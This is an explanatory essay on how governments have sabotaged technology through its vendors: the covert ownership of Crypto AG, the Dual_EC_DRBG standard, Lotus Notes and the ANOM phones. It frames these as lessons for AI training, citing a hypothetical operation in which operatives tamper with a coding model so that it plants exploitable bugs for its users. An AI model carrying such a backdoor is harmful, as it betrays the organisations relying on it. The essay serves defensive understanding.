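# How governments have weakened technology through its vendors, and what carries over to AI training

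## What it means to weaken a product through its vendor

Weakening a product through its vendor is a method of espionage. A state works through the company that makes or supplies a product (the vendor) to tamper with it before the customer receives it. Even a customer who makes no mistakes then installs the hidden flaw along with the product. Governments bought cipher machines from the Swiss firm Crypto AG without knowing that the CIA and West German intelligence owned it. Software companies adopted a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, whose specification the US National Security Agency (NSA) had edited. Intruders widely suspected of working for a state later repurposed the generator in Juniper Networks firewalls. In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, installed an official update containing code that the US government attributed to Russian intelligence.

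The method has drawn new attention because governments and companies now rely on AI models that a small number of developers train. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical operation in which Chinese operatives tamper with the training of an American coding model, so that banks, defence contractors and government agencies that use it introduce exploitable bugs into their own systems. Whether the older ways of gaining access to a product would suit such an operation depends on how they worked and on how closely training a model resembles building a cipher machine or compiling a program.

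### Three routes to the product

A route here means the way a state reaches the product. One route is ownership: the state buys the vendor, usually through intermediaries, and then, as owner, decides what the company builds. The second is influence over a standard, a public specification that many vendors follow. If the specification contains a weakness, vendors build it into their products, believing that they are following good practice. The third is compromise of a build system, the computers and programs that turn source code into finished software. The state breaks in and alters the product after the vendor's programmers have written and reviewed it.

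The NSA described the general approach in a secret budget request, *SIGINT Enabling* (2013). (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of communications.) The agency asked for $254.9 million for a project that would engage American and foreign technology companies to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the designs of their products. The project's listed activities include inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards for public-key technologies, encryption that lets strangers communicate without first sharing a secret. The request is strong evidence of intent and budget but weaker evidence of success, since it lists what the agency hoped to do and the published text does not identify the products.

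Vendors also differ in how much they know. Intelligence services call a person who is aware of a secret arrangement "witting". At some vendors, the managers and engineers taking part know what they are building and for whom. At others, such as Crypto AG, a few people at the top are witting and nearly everyone else believes the product is honest. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring write in *Operation Rubicon* that only a select few knew who owned Crypto AG, and that unwitting employees travelled to client countries to service the machines. SolarWinds, by contrast, was itself a victim of the intrusion. These differences affect secrecy as well as blame. Any witting person might talk, and an unwitting engineer might find the flaw and try in good faith to repair it.

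### Ciphers, programs and models

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message, and a key is the secret value that controls the scrambling. An eavesdropper who knows the procedure but lacks the key should learn nothing. Engineers measure keys in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has nearly 17 million times as many. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) recounts that by 1996 independent researchers had reported breaking 40-bit web encryption within 30 hours on standard hardware.

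Much sabotage therefore makes the eavesdropper's search for the key shorter than the customer thinks it is. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, lists shortening the effective length of the key as a popular method. Another method is to weaken the random-number generator that software uses to create keys, because anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys.

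Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. The build system translates it into machine instructions and packages them as the file that customers install, which is far harder to read. If an intruder makes a change inside the build system, the source code does not change, so a programmer who checks it will find nothing wrong.

Vendors usually add a digital signature to a file before shipping it. The vendor computes the signature from the finished file with a private key that only the vendor should hold, and the customer's computer checks it with a matching public key. A valid signature is good evidence that the file came from whoever holds the private key and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show what happened to the file before the vendor signed it.

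Banerjee and Aarne explain that programmers of conventional software write explicit instructions, whereas an AI model learns its behaviour from patterns in very large bodies of data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers write the program that runs the training, but they don't write the weights by hand.

The training pipeline is the sequence of steps that produces the model. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the public internet. In pre-training, they adjust the model's weights step by step so that it predicts this text better. The largest models train on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Post-training follows, using data mostly from private sources. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers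 adjust the weights further based on people's judgements of the model's answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. After post-training, developers release the model to users.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights, and record each one's error on data held back from training. A developer can sign a checkpoint much as a software vendor signs a file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing at each stage and checking where the model came from, to defend against an intruder who trains a tampered model elsewhere and swaps it in.

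### Backdoors, open access and honest mistakes

People use the word "backdoor" loosely. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon define it more strictly as something a person intentionally puts into a system that compromises the security the user expects, and that the system's implementer knows about but its end user does not. They divide a backdoor into four parts, and it needs all four to work. In a router that accepts a secret factory password, for example, the login prompt is the input source, the comparison with the secret password is the trigger, the code that then skips the normal check is the payload, and the administrator's powers the intruder gains are the privileged state.

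The definition needs care when the vendor is a victim, because the "implementer" who knows of the backdoor is an outsider. Thomas and Francillon mention manufacturers that unknowingly ship other companies' software containing backdoors. In the cases that follow, "backdoor" means a deliberate, hidden weakness that lets whoever knows of it get past a product's protection, no matter who put it there.

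A backdoor differs from an open demand for access because it is hidden. Customers can read about an open demand, contest it or avoid it by buying something else. The White House announced the Clipper chip, which was for encrypting telephone calls, in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993). It told buyers in advance that the government would hold two keys to every device in separate databases and release them only to officials with legal authority for a wiretap. Nobody had to buy one, and the Federal Register notice of the resulting standard (1994) called use of such devices "totally voluntary".

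Honest mistakes can be hard to tell apart from backdoors. In 2006 a developer working on Debian, a free operating system, disabled two lines in its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL because a debugging tool had flagged them. Those lines supplied most of the randomness the software used to make its keys. Without them, affected machines could produce only 32,767 different key pairs, few enough for an attacker to compute them all in advance. The flaw went unnoticed for nearly two years, even though anyone could read the source code. Schneier and colleagues see no reason to think the flaw was deliberate. They still rate it harder to detect and easier to deny than the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, which suggests that a saboteur who cared most about deniability would do well to imitate this kind of mistake.

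A planted weakness that imitates an accidental mistake has a serious drawback for a state, because anybody who finds it can use it. A weakness is exclusive if only the party who planted it can exploit it. The weakness in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG appeared to be exclusive. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe the generator as mathematically guaranteed to have a "skeleton key" that lets anyone who holds it predict all of the output, and remark that an honest designer would not have kept the key. The generator's numbers were also biased, which is a defect in any such generator, but Schneier and colleagues judge that nobody without the key could exploit the planted weakness. Exclusivity tends to reveal intent, because a weakness that fits one party's secret is difficult to pass off as a mistake.

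States want to be the only ones who can exploit a weakness because their own citizens and agencies buy the same products as their targets. The NSA calls this "nobody but us", or NOBUS. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* describes the aim as securing communications against all interception except by methods so complex, difficult or inaccessible that only the United States uses them. *SIGINT Enabling* similarly states that to "the consumer and other adversaries", oddly counting the consumer as an adversary, the systems' security "remains intact".

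A state can keep rivals from exploiting the same weakness by holding either a secret, such as the skeleton key, or resources they lack. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director whom Buchanan quotes, gave the example of a weakness that takes "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit. That kind of advantage lasts until a rival can afford the computers, and the history of 40-bit keys suggests that this may not take long. A secret can last longer, but Schneier and colleagues point out that the state loses control if the secret leaks or somebody steals it.

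### Five questions for every case

To compare weaknesses of such different kinds, Schneier and colleagues rate each one as low, medium or high on ten properties, all from the saboteur's point of view. They concede that the ratings are subjective. Some of the properties, such as how much computing an attack requires, matter less for a comparison between routes. The ones that matter most here come down to five questions:

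1. How many users does the weakness reach?
2. Is it exclusive to the party that planted it?
3. Who must be witting, both to plant it and to keep it in place?
4. Does it survive product updates and outside inspection?
5. Can the state aim it at chosen targets, either by weakening only their copies or by using a widespread weakness only against them?

Lotus Notes, an office program for email and shared documents, shows how to apply these questions. In the 1990s American law restricted the strength of encryption in exported software, and many companies complied by selling 40-bit encryption abroad. Lotus instead complied by using a 64-bit key in the international edition of Notes 4.0 and giving the NSA access to part of it. Each time the program encrypted something, it also encrypted 24 of the key's bits with a public key belonging to the NSA and stored the result alongside the message. The NSA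 could decrypt those 24 bits with its private key and had to search for only the other 40, while everyone else had to search for all 64. To discourage tampering, the program refused to properly decrypt any message whose NSA portion was missing or wrong.

The weakness affected many users. Schneier and colleagues cite an estimate of 400,000 to 500,000 in Sweden alone. Only the NSA could exploit it, as long as the agency kept its private key safe. Many people had to know about the weakness, since Lotus engineers designed at least part of the mechanism, their managers approved it and the government supplied the public key.

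The mechanism's record of survival is mixed. Customers could not easily remove it from a proprietary program, and it seems to have still been present in version 4, but the manual for version 5 no longer mentions it. Lotus described the mechanism in its technical documentation and even presented it as an advantage over competitors' 40-bit products, so outside inspection was hardly a test of whether it would survive, though many users may still not have known about it. That openness makes Notes a borderline case, and Schneier and colleagues call it arguably not surreptitious at all.

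Lotus weakened every message that its international edition encrypted, but the NSA could choose whose messages to collect and open. With any mass-market product, a state can likewise use a weakness against selected people even though every user's copy contains it.

None of the five weaknesses that Schneier and colleagues rate, including Notes and Dual_EC_DRBG, scores high on every property. They think the properties conflict, because a weakness that only its maker can use takes careful design, which tends to bring more people into the secret and makes it harder to claim the weakness was an accident. The reasoning is plausible, but it rests on few deliberate cases, since the other three weaknesses were, as far as anyone knows, honest mistakes.

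## Covert ownership: Crypto AG, 1951 to 2018

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments from the Swiss canton of Zug. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, was a Russian-born Swedish engineer who made a fortune in the Second World War by selling the US Army the design of a portable cipher machine, the M-209. American factories built about 140,000 of them. After the war Hagelin moved his business to Switzerland, partly to escape Swedish taxes and export restrictions. American intelligence first gained influence over the company through Hagelin's friendship with a codebreaker, and eventually bought it.

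Most of the inside story comes from leaked documents. A CIA historian wrote *MINERVA, a History* (MINERVA was the code name for Crypto AG) in about 2004, and officials of the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, later added their own assessments. German, American and Swiss journalists obtained these papers and reported on them in February 2020. Reuvers and Simons (2020) of the Crypto Museum, who advised the journalists on technical matters, used the same papers for a long account, *Operation RUBICON*. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) obtained its own copy of the CIA history. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) expresses no doubt that the document is authentic, but notes that its passages about Switzerland are often imprecise and sometimes wrong. The CIA history also has errors elsewhere. For example, it says that the NSA mathematician Peter Jenks died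 in 1979, but he left the agency that year and lived for another decade. The CIA was also describing its own success, so its claims about how much the operation achieved need more caution than its account of who signed which agreements.

### From a friendship to a purchase

For some years after the war, American and British codebreakers could read the cipher traffic of most countries, largely because those countries used older Hagelin machines. Hagelin's new model, the CX-52, threatened to end this because its wheels moved irregularly, which defeated all existing methods of breaking his machines. In 1950 William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and a close friend of Hagelin, proposed a bargain. Hagelin would sell only "readable" machines, whose messages American codebreakers could break. The CIA would control sales of the CX models, and Hagelin would receive $700,000. A committee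 of Friedman's superiors rejected the idea because they did not trust Hagelin, and rejected a revised version in 1951. Hagelin went home and behaved as if they had accepted. He kept the Americans informed about his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52.

Nobody wrote the resulting agreement down, so its starting date is open to interpretation. Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG* dates it from 1951. The National Security Archive (2020), an American research institute that has published a selection of Friedman's papers, points to a proposal Friedman carried to Zug in February 1955. It believes this was the first agreement to limit the strength of machines sold to particular customers.

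Friedman's report on a 1957 visit describes a planned line of machines with graded security. Countries oriented to the West would get stronger encryption than friendly neutrals such as Finland. Countries of "doubtful orientation", including India, Indonesia and Egypt, would form a third group. Secret marks on the instruction booklets would show insiders which grade each booklet was for.

The booklets mattered because the security of a mechanical cipher machine depends on its settings. With good settings, a CX-52 ran for a long time before its sequence of wheel positions repeated, but bad settings made the sequence short and easy to break. A customer who followed a misleading manual would therefore weaken a sound machine. The National Security Archive finds support for this method in Friedman's letters, but considers the exact means of weakening the early CX-52 unknown.

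The Americans had only limited control while they relied on Hagelin's goodwill. In 1957, as his stock of unsold CX-52s grew, Hagelin secretly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the forbidden list. The CIA replaced the understanding with a written licence in November 1960. It paid Hagelin $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant, and in return he agreed not to sell secure machines to certain countries. NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could still buy anything. In 1963 the NSA obtained stricter rules, and the two agencies agreed to rewrite the manuals to give different customers different instructions for secure operation.

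In 1965, Crypto AG decided to move from mechanical to electronic machines. Its engineers had almost no experience of electronics, so the NSA designed the cipher algorithm for the company's first electronic machine, the H-460. Until then, the agencies had mostly tried to keep secure machines away from certain countries. Now they could supply any country that bought from Crypto AG with machines whose messages they could read. Reuvers and Simons describe this as an unexpected bonus of the licence.

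A French offer may have prompted the agencies to buy Crypto AG. In January 1967 the French cipher bureau approached Hagelin, who was 74, with an offer to buy the company on behalf of the French and German governments. The NSA did not want the French involved and hesitated for two years. In 1969 it agreed that the CIA and the BND should buy Crypto AG as equal partners. The BND acquired the shares on 4 June 1970, and a memorandum of 12 June gave half of them to the CIA.

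Reuvers and Simons put the price at 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million, while other accounts put it at $5.75 million. At the 1970 rate of about 4.3 francs to the dollar, 25 million francs was about $5.8 million and 30 million francs was about $7 million. German officials had earlier spoken of paying 25 to 30 million francs, so the $7 million figure is probably a conversion of the higher sum.

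### Hiding the owners

Hagelin had already disguised his ownership to reduce his taxes. A Liechtenstein holding company owned Crypto AG, and a local law firm, Marxer and Goop, had created the legal entity that officially owned the holding company. Real ownership depended on bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds them. No public register recorded the holder's name, and the lawyers could refuse to discuss a client's affairs.

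The buyers added several intermediaries to hide their ownership. Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft, a German trustee company that is now part of KPMG, bought the rights from Hagelin's foundation with money from the West German government's property office. The trustee passed the ownership papers to the property office, which gave them to the BND. The law firm thought the trustee was the owner, and the trustee thought the property office was. The CIA then received its half directly from the BND, so not even the trustee knew that an American agency was involved.

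Siemens, the German engineering company, nearly became an owner of Crypto AG because the BND could not find the money for its share and asked Siemens to pay. Siemens backed out in December 1969 but agreed to pose as the owner if anybody asked. This cover story was believable because Siemens also provided an advisory board that helped Crypto AG develop products. Through this board, West Germany's codebreaking office could influence Crypto AG's algorithms. The Americans gave advice through Intercom Associates, a CIA cover company whose "consultants" included NSA staff. The NSA also passed some designs through Motorola, whose chief executive believed that Siemens owned Crypto AG.

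Crypto AG even used the disguise to argue against the rumours. In about 2000 its chief executive, Armin Huber, cited the Liechtenstein holding company in a press statement as proof that no outside party could be involved.

### How a cipher can look random and still be readable

Crypto AG's electronic machines used shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. The key determines the starting contents, and the machine then repeats the same few steps:

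1. It reads the bit in the leftmost cell, which becomes the next bit of output.
2. It adds together the bits in certain chosen cells, called taps, counting 1 + 1 as 0.
3. It moves every remaining bit one cell to the left.
4. It puts the sum into the empty cell on the right.

Suppose a register of four cells starts at 1000, with taps on the two leftmost cells. It outputs 1, calculates 1 + 0 = 1 and becomes 0001. Next it outputs 0, calculates 0 + 0 = 0 and becomes 0010. In all, it outputs 100010011010111 before it returns to 1000 and repeats. With well-chosen taps, a register of *n* cells runs for 2^*n* − 1 bits before repeating, so 16 cells give 65,535 bits.

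To encrypt a message, the machine adds the output to it bit by bit, again counting 1 + 1 as 0. The recipient's machine starts from the same key, produces the same output and adds it a second time, which restores the message.

A single register is easy to break, even though its output looks random. If an eavesdropper correctly guesses part of a message, such as a standard opening, he can add the guess to the encrypted version to get the register's output for that stretch. In the four-cell example, the eight bits 10001001 are enough to work out the rest. Each of the last four bits is the sum of some of the four bits before it, which gives four equations, and the only solution is that the taps are on the two leftmost cells. For a register of *n* cells, 2*n* bits of output are enough. Cryptographers call this a known-plaintext attack.

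Designers resist such attacks by combining several registers and using rules more complicated than simple addition. A complicated design is also harder for a customer to judge. Peter Jenks at the NSA found a way to build a shift-register cipher that looked random but that the agency could exploit. He first tried this on a mechanical machine, the CX-52. It could fall into short, breakable cycles, so Jenks gave it much longer ones whose movement followed a pattern he could predict. Hagelin knew about this weakness and did not disclose it. Crypto AG advertised the new machine, the CX-52M, as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

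Reuvers and Simons say that only one device, the CSE-280 voice encryptor, did anything like secretly transmitting its key with each message. In the other machines, the algorithm was weaker than it looked, and anyone who knew how it worked could break it with enough computing power. A persistent story nevertheless says that the machines in general transmitted their keys, much as Lotus Notes gave the NSA part of its key.

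When customers or engineers found a weakness, the NSA designed a replacement algorithm that blocked the attack they had found but still let the agency read the messages, though with more computing power. To repair the HC-520, a portable machine, a skilled engineer had to solder three new memory chips onto the circuit board in place of the old ones.

### Engineers who repaired the weaknesses

Nearly all of Crypto AG's engineers were unaware of the operation, and the competent ones were a constant danger to it. NSA staff who visited the factory in August 1970 noticed that the engineers would modify a machine for almost any customer who asked, and realised that the algorithms would be hard to control.

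Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, repaired weaknesses whenever he thought it necessary. In 1974 he fixed the algorithm of the MCC-314, a device for encrypting many channels at once, after Austrian and Yugoslav customers discovered a weakness that German codebreakers had put there. He also strengthened the CSE-280, which the Syrian army was using, and the NSA could no longer read the Syrian traffic. Heinz Wagner, Crypto AG's chief executive, fired him in March 1977. The CIA and the NSA opposed the dismissal because they feared what an angry former employee might say, and the NSA tried to find Frutiger another job without his knowledge.

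Their fear was justified. Later that year, according to GPDel, the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and that it deliberately weakened machines meant for foreign customers. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and it recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. It took until 1982 to get one. A year later the office concluded that it could neither prove nor conclusively refute the charge, although the machine's circuits did not match the description in its manual.

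Frutiger gave a different account in a 2020 interview with *NZZ am Sonntag*. He said he had known about the operation, cooperated with the CIA and the NSA, and left of his own accord because his conscience troubled him. The minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola give some support to his claim that he knew, since they list him alongside NSA and CIA officers working under cover. If his account is right, the owners had an engineer who knew about the operation and stopped cooperating, which may be even harder to manage than one who doesn't know and does his job too well.

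Jürg Spörndli did not know about the operation, though he came to suspect it. In 1978 Egypt complained about the T-450, which encrypted teleprinter messages. The NSA prepared a fix that left the encryption breakable, but Spörndli had meanwhile designed one that the NSA could not break. After an internal dispute, Crypto AG delivered the NSA's version. In February 1979 Spörndli discovered that he could break the HC-500 series, the company's most important product line, with only 100 characters of known text, or a line or two. Official messages often begin predictably, which helps an attacker guess such text. The NSA had expected its HC-500 algorithm to last at least 20 years, but the machines had been on sale for only about two. Customers had already bought more than 1,700 of them. Spörndli later said that managers had told him several times to replace his own algorithms with weaker ones from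 outside the company.

Wagner had hired another gifted engineer, Mengia Caflisch, in early 1978. She soon broke the HC-500 algorithm as well and exposed weaknesses in other products. She then designed the HC-740, a machine for encrypting data, with an algorithm that the NSA could not break. The agency found out in late 1978, when it could no longer stop production, and Crypto AG built 50 of the machines. The owners allowed the sales because the buyers were banks. In the same year, Yugoslav officials showed two Crypto AG employees that they could break the MCC-314. Two people from the NSA flew to Frankfurt with a replacement algorithm and learned that the company's engineers had already given the Yugoslavs a replacement of their own.

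The owners could replace managers whenever they liked, but the technical work depended on people they could not tell the truth to. A covert owner of an AI developer would face the same difficulty. Crypto AG's owners tried putting a man from Siemens who knew the secret in charge of research. The secrecy made him nervous, and he could not handle angry customers or suspicious colleagues. His successor, also from Siemens, did little better.

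The agencies finally recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, with help from Sweden's signals intelligence service. He joined in about 1980 as scientific adviser and reported directly to the chief executive. His reputation gave him authority over the engineers, and he knew enough mathematics to design weakened algorithms that they would accept as sound. His new HC-500 algorithm, released in 1981, resisted an advanced known-plaintext attack, but the agencies could read messages encrypted with it as easily as those encrypted with the old one. He also reworked strong algorithms that his colleagues had designed before he arrived. The hardest part of his job was explaining to them why this was necessary.

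The secret was safest when the owners relied on one trusted expert, but Widman's skill then let him set conditions. If he did not want to supply a customer with readable machines, he refused, and he insisted on sharing all the technical secrets with Swedish intelligence. He left in January 1995, soon after the CIA became sole owner. He thought joint ownership had kept the two agencies honest, and he was uneasy about what one agency would do alone.

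### What the agencies read

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the cipher messages it intercepted. The CIA history estimates that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29 per cent or less. Figures for the end of the decade show the effect of influencing a machine's design. The NSA could read 96 per cent of the intercepted traffic from electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced, half of the traffic from the CX-52, and about 7 per cent of the traffic from the newest machines made by Gretag, an independent Swiss competitor.

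The 29 per cent is the weakest of these numbers because it depends on a guess about what Crypto AG's customers would otherwise have bought, and it comes from the agency that ran the operation. The percentages also cover only messages that the NSA intercepted. They give no information about the most important adversaries, because the Soviet Union and China relied on their own cryptography and avoided the company, as The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US* (2020) notes.

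The intelligence gathered from Crypto AG's customers was still remarkable. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's traffic. When American forces invaded Panama in 1989, decrypted messages showed that its ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican embassy. The Vatican was also a target, as were several NATO countries. The original agreement allowed all NATO members to buy secure machines, but the NSA gradually removed Greece, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Turkey and Belgium from the list of permitted buyers. The BND objected to spying on its allies.

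Ownership brought in money as well as intelligence, since customers were in effect paying for the surveillance of their own messages. The company's turnover more than tripled between 1970 and 1975, and by about 1980 it had $20 million in cash reserves. The BND spent much of its share of the profits on other operations.

The operation also depended on controlling the alternatives. According to BND documents, Western agencies approached new makers of cipher equipment and offered help with algorithms and export licences in return for products whose encrypted messages the agencies could read. Egypt eventually switched from Crypto AG to an Austrian company, Mils Electronic, without knowing that the BND controlled it. The owners had to fight Gretag by other means, including price cuts and smear campaigns. By the late 1980s, university researchers were studying ciphers openly, and the NSA was finding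 it harder to design weak algorithms that would survive their scrutiny. Some governments, such as Iraq's, had begun to insist on domestic equipment. In 1987, Crypto AG failed to make a profit for the first time under its secret owners.

### Customers and other services learn the weakness

Several customers discovered weaknesses in their machines. Italy and Egypt found the weakness in the H-460 in 1976, and Crypto AG gave each customer a separate new algorithm that the owners could still read. In June 1979, four months after Spörndli discovered the weakness in the HC-500, the Argentine navy found it too and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. He offered the NSA's replacement chips, and Argentina accepted them. The Argentines mainly wanted to use the weakness against neighbouring countries, and they asked Crypto AG to promise not to warn those countries.

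Argentina complained again after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, when it learned that foreign intelligence had broken its ciphers. Widman flew to Buenos Aires, blamed the voice scramblers, which used analogue technology known to be insecure, and insisted that nobody had broken the HC-500 machines. The Argentines believed him and kept buying rigged equipment. A customer who discovered a flaw could easily take it for an ordinary mistake and would naturally ask the vendor to fix it, so the discovery did not necessarily expose the owners.

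The weakness was less exclusive than the Americans wanted, because other services also acquired the knowledge of the algorithm and the computing power needed to exploit it. In 1976 the signals intelligence agencies of Denmark, Sweden and West Germany formed a secret alliance called Maximator, which the Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) explains that the alliance's members exchanged the algorithms of the weakened machines and used them to break diplomatic messages. During the Falklands War the NSA refused to help Britain read Argentina's ciphers, and the Dutch navy supplied the necessary knowledge instead.

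Computing power did not keep other services out either. The NSA used rows of Cray supercomputers, but West Germany's codebreakers, who had none until 1985, apparently did just as well with more efficient programs. A better method can erase an advantage that rests on expensive hardware.

Whoever controls a vendor can use a product update to shut out a former co-owner, though accounts conflict on whether the CIA did this to the BND. When the BND left the partnership, the CIA promised to keep sharing the intelligence, and it says it did. A BND officer says the Americans began changing some of the algorithms, so Germany could no longer decrypt the messages and had to rely on help from Sweden.

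Switzerland obtained access too. From the autumn of 1993, its foreign intelligence service knew that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service collected customer lists and details of the algorithms so that it could break the ciphers itself. Later, with American consent, it received only as much of this information as it needed.

### How the secret came out

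In March 1992, Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's leading salesmen, flew to Tehran, where Iranian authorities arrested him on charges that included spying. According to the Crypto Museum, they interrogated him three times a day and asked whether the company's machines contained backdoors. Bühler did not know that the machines were rigged. The formal charges did not mention rigged equipment, and the CIA later concluded that Iran had probably taken him as a bargaining chip for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. He was released after nine months in prison on bail of $1 million. The BND secretly provided the full amount after the White House refused to let the CIA pay half.

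Back in Switzerland, Bühler accused Crypto AG of selling machines with backdoors, and the company fired him in March 1993. The agencies again opposed the dismissal, and their worries again proved justified when he contacted Frutiger and other colleagues and spoke to the press. In March 1994 he said on television that the BND was behind the company. The federal police questioned him again, along with 20 current and former staff and board members. Only two could describe any tampering. The others had heard only rumours, so they could answer honestly and still reveal little. The police closed the inquiry without establishing who owned Crypto AG.

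The affair helped end the partnership. The BND already disliked American spying on its European allies and could see that Crypto AG would soon need new money. It now feared exposure as well. The CIA bought the German half for $17.1 million and became the sole owner on 30 June 1994.

In December 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* reported the NSA's role and cited the minutes of the 1975 Motorola meeting, which named an NSA cryptographer. Crypto AG dismissed the story as pure invention and stayed in business for more than two decades. When the leaked histories appeared in 2020, Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) noted that the backdoors were already known and only the documents were new. The operation could evidently survive public suspicion as long as nobody could prove who owned the company.

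The CIA's ownership ended in 2018, when Crypto AG's managers bought its Swiss business and a Swedish entrepreneur bought its international business. The entrepreneur may not have known about the CIA's role. After a cabinet meeting on 20 December 2019, before the leaked histories became public, Switzerland's economics department decided to suspend his company's general export licence. According to GPDel, the department apparently wanted to avoid unfavourable press coverage. In July 2020 the company announced that it would lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

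GPDel published its findings that November. The committee held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for Crypto AG's activities because Swiss intelligence had cooperated with the Americans. It found the cooperation legal but thought it wrong that no defence minister before the one then in office had known of it. Within the intelligence service, only successive heads and at most two other employees had known. Swiss services had destroyed many of their files over the years, but the important papers on Crypto AG survived, partly by luck, in a former command bunker that the foreign intelligence service used as a private archive.

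The committee believed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, and it partly credited the authorities' ability to inspect the devices and influence their design. It argued that such access and influence were possible only with suppliers who develop and make their products in Switzerland. However, another Swiss company, which the broadcaster SRF identified as Omnisec, had sold insecure equipment to the federal government. Omnisec's customers included Switzerland's secret services and the bank UBS, according to SRF. Reuvers and Simons list Omnisec, too, as a company that Western intelligence owned.

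### The ANOM phones and the pagers of 2024

Two later operations also used covertly controlled vendors, which the state had set up, or helped to set up, for the purpose. The FBI took control of ANOM, a supposedly secure messaging service for criminals, after closing down a similar company, Phantom Secure, in 2018. An informant who had sold Phantom Secure's phones was developing ANOM as a replacement and offered it to the bureau. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police had a master key built into its encryption, and a copy of each message went to a server where investigators could read it. ANOM's distributors were criminals who recommended the phones to people who trusted them. More than 12,000 devices went into use in over 100 countries. In June 2021 police forces announced the operation and more than 800 arrests.

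ANOM avoided much of the trouble that Crypto AG had with its customers. Criminals could not easily have the phones tested in a government laboratory, and investigators could read the messages without cryptanalysis. But police collect evidence to prosecute people, and prosecutions reveal where the evidence came from. The operation lasted less than three years, while the CIA owned all or part of Crypto AG for 48 years.

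Israel used a controlled supplier to deliver explosives. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded in Lebanon and Syria, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said that BAC Consulting, a firm in Budapest, had made them under licence. *The New York Times*, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front. In November 2024, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged approving the attack.

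For the pager attack, the state needed only a licence to use a respected brand and a front company between the brand and the buyer. It did not need to own the company whose name was on the product. The attackers could choose their victims only roughly, by selling to one organisation, because they could not know who would be holding or standing near each pager when it exploded. They could also do it only once, because Hezbollah learned from the first explosions that its supplier had betrayed it. The NSA, by contrast, could read a customer's messages for decades without the customer being certain of it.

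## Influence over a standard: the Dual_EC_DRBG random-number generator

Crypto AG's owners could weaken only the machines that company sold, and they had to stop its engineers from fixing them. A standard reaches many vendors, and their engineers have good reason to follow it exactly. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a random-number generator that American and international bodies adopted as a standard between 2005 and 2007. They published its formulas and constants in full. The only thing left to hide was a relation between two of the constants, which whoever chose them could know and use as a skeleton key.

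### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Encryption software uses random numbers constantly. Some become secret keys, which an attacker could work out if the generator were predictable. Others, called nonces, are numbers that two computers use once and discard, and they often cross the network unencrypted. The same generator may well produce both kinds.

A computer collects a small amount of true randomness from unpredictable physical events and uses an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to turn it into many numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state. Whenever a program asks for random bits, the generator calculates an output from the state and then updates the state. Only the starting state is random, so anyone who learns the state at any point can calculate every later output. A secure generator must make it impractical to work back from an output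 to the state.

### Arithmetic with points on a curve

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) whose coordinates are whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so only the remainder after division by that prime counts. For example, the point (5, 1) lies on this curve modulo 17. The right-hand side is 5³ + 2 × 5 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1, and the left-hand side is 1² = 1.

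A rule for adding two points always gives another point on the curve or a special point that acts as zero. Multiplying a point by *n* means adding together *n* copies of it. If Q = (5, 1), then 2Q = (6, 3) and 3Q = (10, 6). The nineteenth multiple is zero, after which the sequence starts again with 20Q = Q. Mathematicians say that Q has order 19. The multiples come in pairs that share an x-coordinate:

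| n | nQ | n | nQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 18 | (5, 16) |
| 2 | (6, 3) | 17 | (6, 14) |
| 3 | (10, 6) | 16 | (10, 11) |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 15 | (3, 16) |
| 5 | (9, 16) | 14 | (9, 1) |
| 6 | (16, 13) | 13 | (16, 4) |
| 7 | (0, 6) | 12 | (0, 11) |
| 8 | (13, 7) | 11 | (13, 10) |
| 9 | (7, 6) | 10 | (7, 11) |

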